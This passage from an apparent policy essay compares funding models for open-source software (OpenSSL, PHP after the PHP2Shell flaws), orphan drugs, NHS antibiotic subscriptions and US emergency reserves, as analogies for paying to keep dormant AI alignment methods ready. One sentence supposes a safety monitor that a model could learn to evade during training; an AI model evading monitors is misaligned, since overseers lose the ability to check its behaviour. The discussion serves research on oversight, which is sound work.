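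Selling support did work. Support contracts have been OpenSSL's main source of income since 2020. By 2023 it had just over 70 of them, which paid for eight people to work full time, two more than Marquess had asked for nine years earlier. Many customers wanted OpenSSL to keep fixing an old version while they moved to a new one. Others needed a certificate under FIPS, the US government's standard for cryptographic products, and paid to rebrand OpenSSL's.

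The Linux Foundation has since passed the initiative's work to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which has a grant-making project called Alpha-Omega. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in new grants for open-source security, managed by OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega (announcement cited in PHP Foundation, 2026). One recipient was the PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that pays developers to work on the programming language PHP. Laravel News' *The PHP Foundation Launches an Ecosystem Security Team* reported that the grant covered one full-time post for six months, plus some money for the security team's wider goals. This was a shorter commitment than OpenSSL got in 2014.

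### PHP in October 2026

PHP may run behind as many as 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, called PHP2Shell in the press, that had been in the language for about a decade. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) places both in memory management and error handling, code that nearly every request to a PHP site uses. In one of them, a request that hit PHP's memory limit at a particular moment could leave behind half-finished data, which PHP later treated as valid. On one kind of server with default settings, an attacker without an account could use this to run code.

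Elizabeth Barron, the PHP Foundation's director, said that she was its only full-time employee and worked with 14 contractors, most of them part-time (The Straits Times, *PHP Foundation ‘under-funded’ with only 1 full-time staff member, director says*). The foundation received $730,534 in donations in 2025, more than in 2024 but from substantially fewer donors, according to its *Impact and Transparency Report 2025* (PHP Foundation, 2026). It deliberately spent about $139,000 more than it received after fees, to keep its developers.

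Much of the PHP Foundation's money has come from two companies. Automattic, which runs WordPress.com, and JetBrains, which sells programming tools, have together given more than $1.2 million since 2021, according to Open Collective's *PHP Foundation*, a public ledger of donations. Web-hosting firms depend on PHP for much of their business, but webhosting.today's *Hosting relies on PHP but rarely pays to support it* (2026) counted only three among the foundation's 19 active sponsors. The article attributed this more to habit than to negligence, since the free model had worked for years without anyone having to make a decision about it.

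Some funding came before the crisis. In 2024 the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German government body that funds open-source software, paid for PHP's first external security audit in years. While fixing a problem the auditors had reported, a developer on contract to the PHP Foundation noticed the first signs of the memory flaw. Nobody could find a way to exploit it, other bugs looked more urgent, and the repair stalled. On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif and OpenAI separately reported attacks with the same root cause, and the fix came out ten weeks later.

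Attackers then moved faster than many administrators. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that attackers used PHP2Shell against Check Point's security gateways from 30 October, and that PHP's maintainers patched a further 18 flaws, seven of them critical, on 19 November. Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026) reports that over half of the more than 50 million exposed servers were still unpatched at that point.

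Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*, reported on the day of the fix that the foundation wanted the companies that run on PHP to pay for its security. Open Collective lists two large donors who first gave in October. Chainguard, a software security company, gave $50,000, and an individual gave $12,000. Either gift may have come before the flaws became public, and together they would cover about a month of the foundation's spending at its 2025 rate. On 25 November *PHP2Shell Proved PHP Needs Your Money, with Ben Marks*, a PHP Architect podcast episode, was still urging listeners to give and to persuade their employers to do so. It is unclear whether larger sums had followed by December. PHP may also have needed a rescue fund less than OpenSSL did, because the Linux Foundation had already paid it $183,500 since June.

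### How the funding models compare

Besides pooled pledges and support contracts, three newer models are in use or under discussion.

The Sovereign Tech Agency pays for specific work it considers in the public interest. It has given the PHP Foundation about $214,000 since February 2024, and its projects include 530 hours of work on how PHP handles streams of data.

The Open Source Pledge is a group of companies that promise to pay maintainers directly. Sentry, a software company, started it in October 2024. Sentry reports in *We just gave a million dollars to Open Source maintainers* that the 37 members have so far paid $8,421,535, and explains how it divided its own $1 million this year. Nearly half went to thanks.dev, a service that scans a company's code for the packages it relies on and pays their maintainers. Sentry also hired researchers to help find dependencies that such scans miss,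 and gave $305,000 to foundations, including $45,000 to PHP's.

The newest idea is to charge for package registries, the online stores from which programmers' tools download shared code trillions of times a year. ITmedia (2026), a Japanese technology news outlet, reported that on 16 September OpenSSF declared the free model unsustainable and called for large companies to pay as customers. Twelve companies and organisations, including Google and Microsoft, endorsed the statement. Many registries have been running on donated cloud computing with teams of two or three people.

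| Model | Amount | Length | Who decides where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled corporate pledges (Core Infrastructure Initiative) | Several million dollars in all | Three years for OpenSSL | A steering group, mainly funders, with expert advice |
| Sovereign Tech Agency | About $214,000 to the PHP Foundation since 2024 | Project by project | The agency |
| Open Source Pledge | $8.4 million in two years | Each company's yearly budget | Each company |
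| Linux Foundation grants of March 2026 | $12.5 million | Six months for PHP's security post | Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF |
| Charges to heavy users of registries | Would depend on use | As long as companies keep downloading | The registry |
| Support contracts (OpenSSL) | From $20,000 a year each in 2014 | As long as customers need help | Customers, by what they buy |

How much money an organization raises depends a good deal on which organization is asking. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) compares the Linux Foundation's 2024 income of $292 million with the $2.4 million of the Apache Software Foundation, whose projects rely on volunteers and sponsorship. A fund for unused alignment methods would probably do better inside an established institution than through its own appeal.

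The length of the funding looks like the bigger problem. The Linux Foundation's grants are generous by open-source standards, but a six-month post might cover one round of porting and retesting, and an unused method has to be ready in some unknown future year. Sponsorship isn't much steadier. The PHP Foundation sells membership at $12,000, $24,000 and $100,000 a year, and at the end of each calendar year it drops sponsors that have not given enough to keep their level. The only income OpenSSL considered sustainable came from customers who kept needing something from it.

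### A method with no users

OpenSSL had a huge number of users who could have paid for its upkeep, but mostly didn't. When no developer uses an alignment method, there are no users to ask for money, so several of these funding models fail.

Registry charges raise nothing for a package that nobody downloads. The Open Source Pledge, as Sentry practises it, has the same limit, because a scan of a developer's code won't find methods the developer doesn't use. PHP-style sponsorship offers a company a logo on a website, a seat on an advisory board and the goodwill of programmers it may want to sell to. Few people have heard of most dormant alignment methods, so sponsoring them would earn a company little goodwill. These funding schemes could still help indirectly by paying for the shared libraries that research code depends on. But well-funded libraries also change, which can break old code.

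Support contracts are harder to judge as a way to fund unused methods, because developers don't usually buy help with software they don't run. But OpenSSL's code was free, and its customers paid for a certificate and the time of people who knew the code, which free riders could not get. The maintainers of an unused method could likewise publish it and sell developers the right to call on their staff in an emergency.

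In the earlier example, which used invented figures, an archive cost $0.1 million a year and saved two months, which is worth $0.2 million a year to a firm that bears a tenth of the loss from delay. Five firms paying OpenSSL's 2014 minimum of $20,000 would cover the archive. Keeping skilled people on call would cost closer to the $1 million of full upkeep. Each firm would also have to believe that it might one day need a method it has so far chosen not to use, whereas OpenSSL's customers already had the software in their products.

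Grants from a public body or a committee are the kind of funding best suited to software without users, because the funder can choose projects on other grounds. The Sovereign Tech Agency didn't need PHP's users to buy anything, and the steering group of the Core Infrastructure Initiative could in principle have supported any project its members agreed on. In practice, both have chosen software that is widely used. The initiative looked for projects "in the critical path" of computing and the internet, and the Linux Foundation defended its grants by pointing to the millions of people who would go on using the software. A dormant method is by definition outside that path, so a committee would need another test, such as the chance that a developer will need the method multiplied by the harm a delay would do. That is a weaker case to put to a board than the one for OpenSSL, which was known to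 have users, because the committee would be guessing that the chance of need was, for example, one in ten.

A crisis is also less likely to bring in money for dormant alignment methods. After Heartbleed, everyone knew which software had failed and whom to pay. If an AI system causes harm that a lapsed method would have prevented, people will probably blame the model or its training, not the missing method. Emergency money would then go to security and to methods already in use, which is where OpenAI and Anthropic put their effort during the pauses of 2026. A fund for dormant methods therefore depends on people who will pay before anything has gone wrong. The German audit of 2024 and the grants of March 2026 show that some people will, but both were for software that much of the internet runs on.

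A method with no users is cheaper to maintain, because its maintainers can change it freely and don't have to answer bug reports. PHP's maintainers could not fix the memory flaw without risking damage to thousands of third-party extensions. Between July and October, PHP's security team also published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

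PHP's finances also offer a rough check on the earlier assumption that maintaining one alignment method costs $1 million a year. The PHP Foundation spent $784,376 in 2025 on a whole programming language. The full cost of maintaining PHP is higher, because the foundation's contractors wrote only 42% of the changes to PHP's core that year and Barron considers the language badly underfunded. AI researchers are also expensive. Still, a method with a modest amount of code and no large components to retrain should cost well under $1 million a year, which would make its upkeep easier to justify.

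### Can money buy reviewers?

Some maintainers would object that all these models treat a shortage of qualified people as a shortage of money. PHP's experience supports this objection. In 2024 its foundation received about $600,000 after fees, had just been through an audit, and was paying the developer who spotted the problem, but the fix still took two years. The security team drew up several repairs, but one would have broken older software, another created a new way to knock servers offline, and a third required changes to all those extensions. The team decided by consensus and feared choosing wrongly. Few developers knew that part of PHP well enough to help, and they had other duties. The foundation called the delay a "structural failure" and blamed the decision process as well as the lack of resources. The team has begun to move towards majority decisions, which requires very little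 money.

AI is adding to maintainers' workload. Barron said that PHP now receives nearly twice as many proposed changes as a year ago, while the number of contributors has not doubled. Zorz reports that six authors writing for the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, have the same worry. AI tools make code easy to write and submit, but a trusted maintainer still has to judge each submission. Dormant methods would face the same bottleneck if AI agents ported them, because a person who knows the method would still have to check the agents' work.

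The objection is strongest against money that arrives during an emergency. After the reports of August 2026 showed how dangerous the memory flaw was, the PHP Foundation put several people on it full time, and they eventually worked through weekends and around the clock. The foundation says this would have been impossible without its funding. Most of those people were already in place; the foundation had created a security team in May and added a developer in July to help with security reports. OpenSSL took nine years to grow from one employee to eight. Money does seem to buy reviewers, though slowly, where enough people already have the right knowledge.

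PHP could recruit from a large community of programmers who use the language every day, and the leader of its security team had already managed a PHP release. The few people who know a dormant alignment method are mostly its inventors and some colleagues, who have moved on to other work, so a payer who waits for a crisis may find nobody to hire. The payer should therefore probably fund people first, and for much longer than six months. One part-time post lasting five years, whose holder ports the method to each new generation of models and trains a successor, would be worth more than the same money spent on a large team for six months. The holder should have the time and authority to repair the method as well as test it. The 2024 audit gave PHP's developers a lead on a critical flaw, but the flaw was still there two years later.

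## Can the incentives for orphan drugs be copied?

Drugs for rare diseases have the opposite problem from OpenSSL, because patients and insurers would pay but each drug has very few of them. In the early 1980s, 20 to 25 million Americans had one of about 5,000 rare diseases, according to *Special FDA designations for drug development*, but each disease had too few patients to repay the cost of developing a drug. Companies also struggled to find enough patients for large trials, so they mostly neglected these diseases.

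The US Orphan Drug Act, which took effect in January 1983, was meant to change that. At first it covered drugs whose US sales would not cover their development costs. In 1984 Congress widened it to include drugs for any disease affecting fewer than 200,000 people in the US, as *Incentives for orphan drug research and development in the United States* explains. A drug for a more common disease can still qualify if the company could not recover its costs.

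### What the Act offers

The best-known incentive is *market exclusivity*. For seven years after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves an orphan drug, no other company may sell the same drug for the same disease. FDA's *The Story Behind the Orphan Drug Act* notes that this applies even to unpatented drugs. Companies with strong, long-lasting patents gain little from exclusivity. Among orphan drugs with new active ingredients approved up to 2007, it lengthened average protection by only 0.8 years.

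The other incentives lower the cost of development. Companies could originally claim a tax credit of up to 50% of their spending on clinical trials, but TechTarget reports that the 2017 tax law cut this to 25%. The FDA also waives its application fee, which can exceed $3 million, advises companies on designing trials with few patients, and awards grants for the trials. Miller, Mueller and colleagues (2020), in *FDA orphan products clinical trial grants*, counted more than 700 grants since 1983, which led to more than 70 approvals.

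### What followed

Approvals rose a great deal, but the size of the increase depends on the baseline. Pharmaceutical Executive, a trade magazine, counts 10 drugs for rare diseases in the decade before the Act, or one a year. *Incentives for orphan drug research* cites an estimate that 58 drugs approved between 1967 and 1983 would have qualified, or between three and four a year.

*A comprehensive study of the rare diseases and conditions* (Fermaglich and Miller, 2023) uses the FDA's database of *designations*, which recognise that a drug in development is for a rare disease. The agency granted 6,340 designations between 1983 and 2022, and 882 of them led to at least one approval, about 22 a year. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because one drug can have several designations. *Investigating the landscape of US orphan product approvals* (Miller and Lanthier,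 2018) includes new uses and new formulations of existing drugs among the approvals.

The Act can't be credited with the whole increase. Fermaglich and Miller, who both work at the FDA, attribute the approvals to scientific advances as well as financial incentives. A count of approvals can't separate the two effects without a comparison to similar diseases that didn't qualify for the incentives, such as those just above the 200,000-patient limit.

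The approvals covered 392 of roughly 7,000 rare diseases. This low coverage is consistent with the incentives mostly helping drugs that were already close to profitable, though many rare diseases are also hard to treat.

Critics object that companies have used the Act for drugs that would have made money anyway. The 200,000 limit counts only patients with the rare disease, so a company can win approval for that disease and earn most of its money from common ones. Pharmaceutical Executive's review of the Act's first 30 years found that 9% of approved orphan drugs had become blockbusters, including Abilify and Cialis. *Evidence available and used by the Food and Drug Administration* mentions claims that orphan drugs are now at least as profitable as others. A fund for dormant alignment methods could avoid this by ending payments once a frontier developer adopts the method.

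### Which incentives work without buyers?

Dormant methods don't have even the few buyers that orphan drugs have, so exclusive rights to sell one would earn nothing until a crisis, and probably too little even then. In the earlier example, which used invented figures, a developer bearing a tenth of the loss from delay would save $7.5 million in a crisis by having a maintained method, $5 million of it on delay and the rest on rebuilding. Even if the owner of the exclusive rights could charge that developer the full $7.5 million, a one in ten chance of a crisis each year would give the owner an expected $0.75 million a year, while upkeep costs $1 million a year.

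Exclusivity could also slow adoption. A developer that has paused training for 11 days would first have to negotiate a licence with an owner who knows how badly it needs the method. And since dormant methods are already published, a government would have to take away everyone's existing freedom to use them in order to grant exclusivity.

A tax credit works better. At the current US rate of 25%, upkeep would cost that developer $0.75 million a year, exactly what it is worth to the developer. At the original rate of 50%, the developer would come out $0.25 million ahead, but it would still do better if a rival paid for the upkeep. A credit is also worth little to universities and nonprofits, which employ many of the people who know these methods and pay little or no income tax. And a credit leaves the choice of method to the developer, which might claim it for research it was going to do anyway.

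Grants are the easiest orphan drug incentive to copy, because they pay for the work whether or not anyone buys the result. The FDA's grants are a good model for funding the first serious test of a method that no frontier developer has tried, since such a test, like a clinical trial, is a single project with a definite end. They are a weaker model for funding upkeep, which has no end date. About one FDA grant in ten led to an approval, and a funder of first tests of alignment methods should expect most of them to fail too.

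Alignment methods have no application fee to waive, so the nearest equivalent would be free computing or free access to a developer's private model. The FDA's advice on trial design may also be worth copying. If a developer told maintainers what evidence would persuade it to use a method, they could collect that evidence before a crisis.

### Antibiotics kept in reserve

New antibiotics are a closer match, because doctors try not to use them. The more a hospital uses an antibiotic, the sooner bacteria become resistant to it, so doctors keep new ones for infections that older drugs can't treat. A company paid by the packet therefore earns very little from a valuable antibiotic and has a reason to encourage overuse.

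In 2019 the National Health Service (NHS) in England and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments for it, began a pilot to pay companies a fixed annual fee for antibiotics, however much the NHS used. They chose Shionogi's cefiderocol and Pfizer's ceftazidime-avibactam. Since July 2022 each company has received £10 million a year under contracts of up to ten years, with a break clause after three.

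To set the fee, the NHS needed an estimate of what access to each drug was worth. Woods, Kearns and Schmitt (2025), in *Assessing the Value of New Antimicrobials*, describe how their academic team made these estimates. The team measured benefits in *quality-adjusted life years* (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health, and assumed that producing one elsewhere in the NHS cost £20,000. They modelled patients in a few important situations, extended the results to other likely uses, and forecast the number of resistant infections over 20 years.

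The evidence was poor because the trials that won approval for the drugs had mostly left out patients with highly resistant infections, whom the NHS most wanted to treat. The team relied instead on laboratory tests of whether a drug stops bacteria from growing, and had to estimate from the results how the drugs would affect patients' survival. Researchers have a similar problem when they test an alignment method on an open-weight model and want to know how it would work on a private one.

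The estimated benefits were modest because most highly resistant infections still respond to some older drug, though often a more toxic one, and the patients tend to be old and ill. NICE's committee thought the model left out some benefits, such as insurance against a sharp rise in resistance, and raised both estimates substantially.

| | Cefiderocol | Ceftazidime-avibactam |
|---|---|---|
| Model's estimate over 20 years | 5,400 QALYs | 3,700 QALYs |
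| Committee's estimate | 16,200 QALYs | 8,800 QALYs |
| Value of the model's estimate at £20,000 per QALY | £108 million | £74 million |
| Value of the committee's estimate | £324 million | £176 million |
| Fees over ten years | £100 million | £100 million |

Both contracts are good value on the committee's figures, but on the model's figures the NHS roughly breaks even on cefiderocol and overpays for the other drug. This comparison is rough, because it doesn't discount later fees and ignores whatever the NHS pays after the contracts end. But it shows how much depended on the committee's judgment. Woods and colleagues criticise that judgment, pointing out that some of the benefits the committee used to justify its higher figures were already in the model.

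### The second round

Under the rules in NHS England's *Antimicrobial products subscription model*, NICE now has an expert panel score the evidence for each antibiotic against published criteria. England pays £5 million a year for a drug that scores at least 50% of the maximum, and the fee rises in steps to £20 million for a score of 80% or more. The first contract lasts three years. The NHS can extend it to a maximum of 15 years, move the drug to a different payment band, or end the contract if the drug is no longer worth the fee. In return, companies guarantee supply and stop tying their sales staff's pay to antibiotic sales.

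The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Expanded ‘subscription model’ for new antibiotics to be funded with £100m* (2024) reported an annual budget of £100 million for this round. That is enough for five drugs in the top band or twenty in the bottom one.

The process has been slow. According to NHS England's guidance, the chosen procedure takes six to eight months from advertisement to signed contracts. NHS England invited bids in August 2024, and its tender notice gave a start date of 1 April 2026. In June 2026 a health minister told Parliament in a written answer (Hodgson 2026, *Antimicrobials*) that bidders should expect awards in November and contracts from the first quarter of 2027. Several generations of AI models could be released in that time while an alignment method sat unused.

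It is too early to say whether subscriptions lead companies to develop more antibiotics, because two contracts are a small sample. Woods and colleagues also note that such an incentive needs several countries to act together. The EU adopted a reform of its medicines law on 25 November 2026 that includes a voluntary subscription model, and *EU pharmaceutical reform adopted* (2026), from the German Center for Infection Research (DZIF), reports calls for Germany to put it into practice.

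The proposed American equivalent is the PASTEUR Act, which would pay companies for access to new antibiotics rather than for the amount sold. Members of Congress have introduced versions of it since 2020, but Congress doesn't appear to have passed any. Another bipartisan bill, the Stop Superbugs Act, would provide push funding. It would have the National Institutes of Health help with clinical trials of new antibiotics, according to CIDRAP's *Lawmakers seek to boost new antibiotic development*.

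### Vouchers and purchase commitments

A *transferable voucher* rewards a company for one product with a privilege it can use on another or sell. US law has offered vouchers to companies that develop drugs for rare childhood diseases, and the holder can get a faster FDA review of a different drug. BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade association, describes this programme as an addition to the Orphan Drug Act's incentives. A voucher can work for a product with no buyers because its value comes from a different product that does have buyers. But AI models don't go through an approval process like the FDA's, so a voucher would have little to speed up. Even if they did, it would be odd to reward a company for maintaining a safety method by shortening a model's safety review.

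In an *advance purchase commitment*, a buyer promises to pay a set price for a product that doesn't exist yet, provided it meets a specification. Nobody needs to buy copies of a published method, but a funder could promise a fixed sum to the first team that gets it working on a model of a certain size. This would suit a first serious test or a difficult port, but it would not pay anyone to keep the method working the following year.

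### An availability payment for a dormant method

A fixed fee for readiness fits upkeep better. The sketch below borrows its structure from the UK contracts.

| Term | UK antibiotic subscription | Availability payment for a dormant method |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The company that makes the drug | A team that keeps the code and employs people who know the method |
| Promise | Guaranteed supply | A working version on a new model within an agreed number of days, for any developer that asks |
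| Proof | Clinical and laboratory evidence, then performance reports | A drill on an unfamiliar model every six months |
| Judge | Expert panel run by NICE | Expert panel independent of the payer and the team |
| Fee | £5 million to £20 million a year, by score | The cost of upkeep plus a modest margin |
| Length | Three years, extendable to 15 | Three years, extendable until a developer adopts the method or it fails its drills |

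The drill matters most, because the team has an interest in reporting that its method still works. The panel should choose a recent open-weight model that the team hasn't prepared for, set a deadline, and compare the method with the simplest rival. It could also ask an engineer from outside the team to repeat the work using only the documentation, to check whether the method depends on one person.

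A public body could keep a set of recent open models with known faults for testing alignment methods, and replace them as newer models come out. Teams maintaining different methods could then run their drills on the same models, which would make the results comparable. UKHSA, the UK's public health agency, recently made a similar collection of 145 samples of drug-resistant bacteria available to researchers. Most were collected in the last five years, because a treatment developed against older bacteria may fail against current infections.

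The panel should include someone from a frontier developer, who would know what prevents a method from working in a real training system. That person shouldn't have the deciding vote, since a developer that rejected a method has a stake in the decision. NHS England publishes its criteria before companies apply, and plans to publish each drug's scores and the panel's reasons after the award. The alignment panel could do the same at little cost.

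The contract doesn't need to copy the way the NHS separates payment for antibiotics from their use. The NHS does this because using an antibiotic makes it less effective, but most alignment methods lose nothing when people use them. A payer could therefore safely add a bonus when a developer activates the method. The possible exception is a monitor that a model could learn to evade if developers used it during training. Like an antibiotic, such a monitor might be worth holding back so that it stays effective.

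### Can anyone set the price?

The most serious objection is that nobody knows what it is worth to keep a dormant alignment method ready for use. For antibiotics, the NHS had a count of resistant infections, laboratory results and an agreed price for a year of healthy life. No comparable measurements exist for a dormant alignment method. Antibiotics kept in reserve also have some users. The model forecast that between about 8,700 and 25,000 patients would start cefiderocol over 20 years, whereas a dormant method may never have a user.

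Even with much better data, the antibiotic valuations were very uncertain. For cefiderocol, the combined uncertainties gave a range of 419 to 4,864 QALYs, and the committee chose a figure more than three times the top of that range. The NHS signed the contracts anyway. So a buyer can pay for something whose value is uncertain, but the price may not be right. Woods and colleagues doubt that the points system solves this problem, because the same uncertainties remain and some criteria, such as novelty, don't correspond clearly to better health. A points system for alignment methods would have the same weakness.

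A better reply is that upkeep doesn't need such an exact price. An antibiotic subscription has to reward a company for years of risky research, so the size of the payment determines which drugs companies will try to develop. This is why Woods and colleagues object to basing payment on development costs, which would give companies no incentive to develop the most valuable drugs. A dormant method already exists, so the payer only has to cover the cost of maintaining it. The payer needs to know whether the benefit exceeds that cost, not by how much. In the earlier example, a maintained method saves everyone together an expected $52.5 million if a developer needs it, so $1 million a year of upkeep is worth paying for when the yearly chance of need is at least about 2%. A panel can judge whether the chance is above 2% more easily than it can name the exact figure.

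Woods and colleagues also suggest making such judgments more cheaply by asking experts for the most important numbers and putting them into a simple model that works for many drugs. The rule for deciding when upkeep is worth its cost could serve as that model for alignment methods. Experts would need to estimate the loss from a month's delay only once for each fault, because it would be the same for every method that addresses that fault. They would then estimate each method's chance of working and the time that upkeep saves. A full appraisal of each method, like the one NICE commissioned for each antibiotic, would make little sense because it could easily cost more than a year of upkeep.

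## How are emergency reserves paid for, and do they work when needed?

An availability payment buys readiness, and governments have paid to keep physical goods ready for decades. The United States keeps medicines, cargo ships and crude oil for emergencies that may never come. Like unused alignment methods, these reserves look wasteful in years without an emergency. Audits and drills have shown what happens to them while they go unused.

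### The medical stockpile

The Strategic National Stockpile holds vaccines, antidotes, ventilators and other supplies, which the federal government sends to states when their own run out. Congress funds it each year. According to *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023), an audit by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, another part of the department often makes the first purchase of a new drug, under a separate programme for defence against biological, chemical and nuclear attack. The stockpile then has to store the drug and replace it when it expires, so every addition raises its running costs. The stockpile's own budget has stayed fairly flat since 2002 and fell overall between 2010 and 2017.

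Managers set aside money for staff, utilities and security before they buy anything. This protects the warehouses, but purchases and replacements must share what is left. Until 2018 the stockpile belonged to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and its officials said they could not request more money without taking it from the agency's other programmes.

Under the Shelf Life Extension Program, the Food and Drug Administration tests samples of stored medicines and extends the expiry dates of batches that are still good. This is similar to revalidation and costs much less than replacing everything on schedule.

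The stockpile's distribution system worked in 2020, but the stockpile held far too little. In two weeks in March it shipped about 90% of its supplies relevant to COVID-19, including some 12 million N95 masks. Its managers had planned mainly for deliberate attacks and influenza. They had bought few masks and gowns because hospitals could normally get them from commercial suppliers, but in the pandemic every hospital wanted them at once.

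An annual review was supposed to find gaps in the US emergency medical stockpile, but the last one before the Covid-19 pandemic covered 2016, and the committee responsible did not meet from 2018 to 2020. In August 2019, a four-day exercise called Crimson Contagion showed that the country could not get enough protective equipment in a pandemic. The report on the exercise came out in January 2020, the month of the first US cases, too late to act on.

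Emergency money then arrived quickly. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reports that relief funds for stockpile supplies came to $6.1 billion in 2020 and 2021, compared with nearly $5 billion for other supplies over the seven years from 2015.

### The ventilators

Some of the ventilators in the stockpile did not work. The New York Times reported that the maintenance contract had expired at the end of summer 2019. A protest over the next contract delayed the handover, and the new contractor, Agiliti, did not get the $38 million job until late January 2020. 24x7, a magazine about medical equipment, repeated the newspaper's count of 2,109 ventilators out of action because maintenance had stopped.

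Both the number and the cause are in some doubt. HHS gave CNN a different count, of 16,660 ventilators on hand and another 2,425 in maintenance (about one in eight of the total), according to ABC17 News' *US spent $200 million sending 8,722 ventilators around the world*. The department also disputed the cause, telling CNN in a report carried by the television station KVIA that the maintenance was routine. Some machines are always being serviced, so the lapse may explain only part of the number in maintenance. But California and New York both reported receiving ventilators that did not work.

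Most of the value of maintaining the ventilators came from avoiding delay, as in the earlier example of a dormant method. Between March and May 2020, HHS signed contracts worth nearly $2.9 billion for about 198,000 new ventilators, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *HHS Did Not Fully Comply With Federal Requirements*. At that price, roughly $14,600 each, replacing all 2,425 machines would have cost about $35 million, slightly less than Agiliti's contract. But suppliers had until the end of 2020 to deliver the new machines, and hospitals were short of them in April.

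HHS has since become more careful. In July 2021 it gave Agiliti an urgent, noncompetitive $16.9 million contract to store and maintain ventilators and prepare them for use, according to a federal notice reproduced by SAM Daily (2021). The agency that runs the stockpile now has every ventilator serviced once a year, twice as often as the manufacturers recommend, according to ASPR's *SNS held Ventilator Maintenance*.

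### The cargo ships

The US government also owns cargo ships for moving military equipment overseas in a war. The Maritime Administration maintains a group of them called the Ready Reserve Force, which had 46 ships according to DVIDS, the US military's news service. The Navy's Military Sealift Command keeps others. Taxpayers pay the whole cost because the ships sit idle most of the time with reduced crews.

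Since 1994 the military has tested this fleet with unannounced drills called Turbo Activation. Each selected ship has five days to take on a full crew and get its living quarters and cargo gear ready, and often goes straight out on a sea trial.

In March 2019 the heads of US Transportation Command and the Maritime Administration warned Congress about the state of the sealift fleet. That September the military activated 33 of its 61 reserve ships at once, the largest such test Transportation Command had ever run, according to Defense News' *The US military ran the largest stress test of its sealift fleet* (2019).

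The success rate depends on the measure used. gCaptain's *Turbo Activation* reports that one of the 33 ships failed to sail, a success rate of 97%. The Maritime Executive's *Activation Exercise Reveals Challenges Facing U.S. Sealift Fleet* (2019) reports that 27 ships (81.8%) were ready for sea within five days, just above the target of 80%. But Inside Defense reported that only 39 of the 61 ships in the whole fleet (63.9%) counted as ready for tasking. Some ships that sailed also performed badly. None of the large vehicle carriers completed its speed run, and one could reach only 18 knots because bolts holding its turbocharger had sheared. The military put the fleet's success rate at this stage at 77.8%.

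Transportation Command multiplied the last three rates together and got 40.7%, according to gCaptain's *Turbo Activation 19-Plus*. It published the figure, which was below its goal of 85%, and concluded that the fleet needed new investment.

### The oil reserve

Congress created the Strategic Petroleum Reserve in 1975, after the oil embargoes of that decade. The Department of Energy stores the crude oil in salt caverns at four sites in Texas and Louisiana. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives figures for both the oil and the equipment in *Energy Security* (2026).

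| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Refilling the reserve to capacity, at about $80 a barrel | About $20 billion |
| Funds from Congress in 2025 to buy oil | $171 million |
| Funds from Congress in 2025 to maintain and repair the sites | $218 million |
| Project to extend the life of the sites, planned since 2015 | $1.4 billion |
| Other major maintenance, 2014 to 2025 | Just over $11 million a year |
| Backlog of major maintenance, December 2025 | About $230 million |

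The routine spending of $11 million a year comes to less than three cents for each barrel in the reserve at the end of 2025. This excludes staff, security, well repairs and the life-extension project, so storage costs more in total. But $11 million is very little for replacing worn pumps and pipes at sites holding oil worth about $33 billion at $80 a barrel. Department officials told GAO that they were in a constant cycle of emergency repairs, which usually cost more than planned ones.

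The life-extension project was meant to fix this. Congress paid for it by authorising the sale of oil from the reserve. Delays and rising costs led the department to drop one of the four sites from the project. At another, the contractor installed some valve controls too high to reach without a ladder.

Congress also sold oil to pay for unrelated federal priorities. Of the nearly 170 million barrels it has ordered sold, about 119 million were sold for this purpose between 2017 and 2023. *GAO Confirms NTUF Warnings on the Strategic Petroleum Reserve*, from the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, complains that Congress treated the reserve as a way to balance its books. The complaint seems fair. Emergency sales in 2022 raised about $17 billion that could have bought replacement oil, according to the Congressional Research Service, but purchases, other expenses and withdrawals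 by Congress have used it up. The largest withdrawal was $10.4 billion, which Congress took in exchange for cancelling 140 million barrels of planned sales.

The US Strategic Petroleum Reserve has released oil whenever a president or Congress has ordered it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it released 180 million barrels over six months, though staff had to repair leaking pipes and pumps. This was its hardest test so far, but the oil flowed at only about a fifth of the maximum rate the sites were designed for. The Department of Energy had written reports on much smaller test sales, but it never formally evaluated this release.

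By December 2025 the reserve could pump oil out at only 61% of its design rate. Construction had closed one site, and two others were slower partly because their caverns held too little oil. The sales had therefore reduced how fast the reserve could release oil as well as how much it held. In March 2026 the department began releasing another 172 million barrels because of the war in Iran, while the law still required it to sell 92.6 million more by 2031.

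### Vaccine factories on standby

A government can also pay to reserve the capacity to make something. After the 2009 influenza pandemic, the US government contracted with a few companies to keep factories available for emergency vaccine production, including Emergent BioSolutions' plant in Baltimore. In May 2020, Emergent received a $628 million contract connected with the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccines, according to Good Morning America.

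Emergent's factory made 525 million doses of vaccine that nobody could use, according to the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2022), including 135 million produced after August 2021, when its problems were already well known. Congressional investigators said that senior executives had received warnings about quality for years and had covered up the problems, and that Emergent collected $330 million before the government ended the contract, according to AP's *House panel alleges cover-up by contract vaccine maker*. Emergent replied that it had hosted dozens of visits from regulators, some at its own invitation.

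The government mistakenly treated an available factory as a working one. It awarded Emergent the 2020 contract despite a history of serious deficiencies, according to staff of the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. A standby contract that required Emergent to make a real batch to regulators' standards every year would probably have exposed the problem in time to fix it or choose another factory.

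### Lessons for a dormant method

The stockpile inherited the running costs of drugs that another office had bought, and the oil reserve's maintenance lost out for years to more urgent demands. Whoever adds a dormant method to a collection should therefore commit money for its upkeep at the same time. Suppose a fund has $5 million a year and adds one method annually, each costing $1 million a year to maintain. By the fifth year it has no money left for a sixth method, and its managers will be tempted to spread the same money more thinly. Moving one method to the archive would be better.

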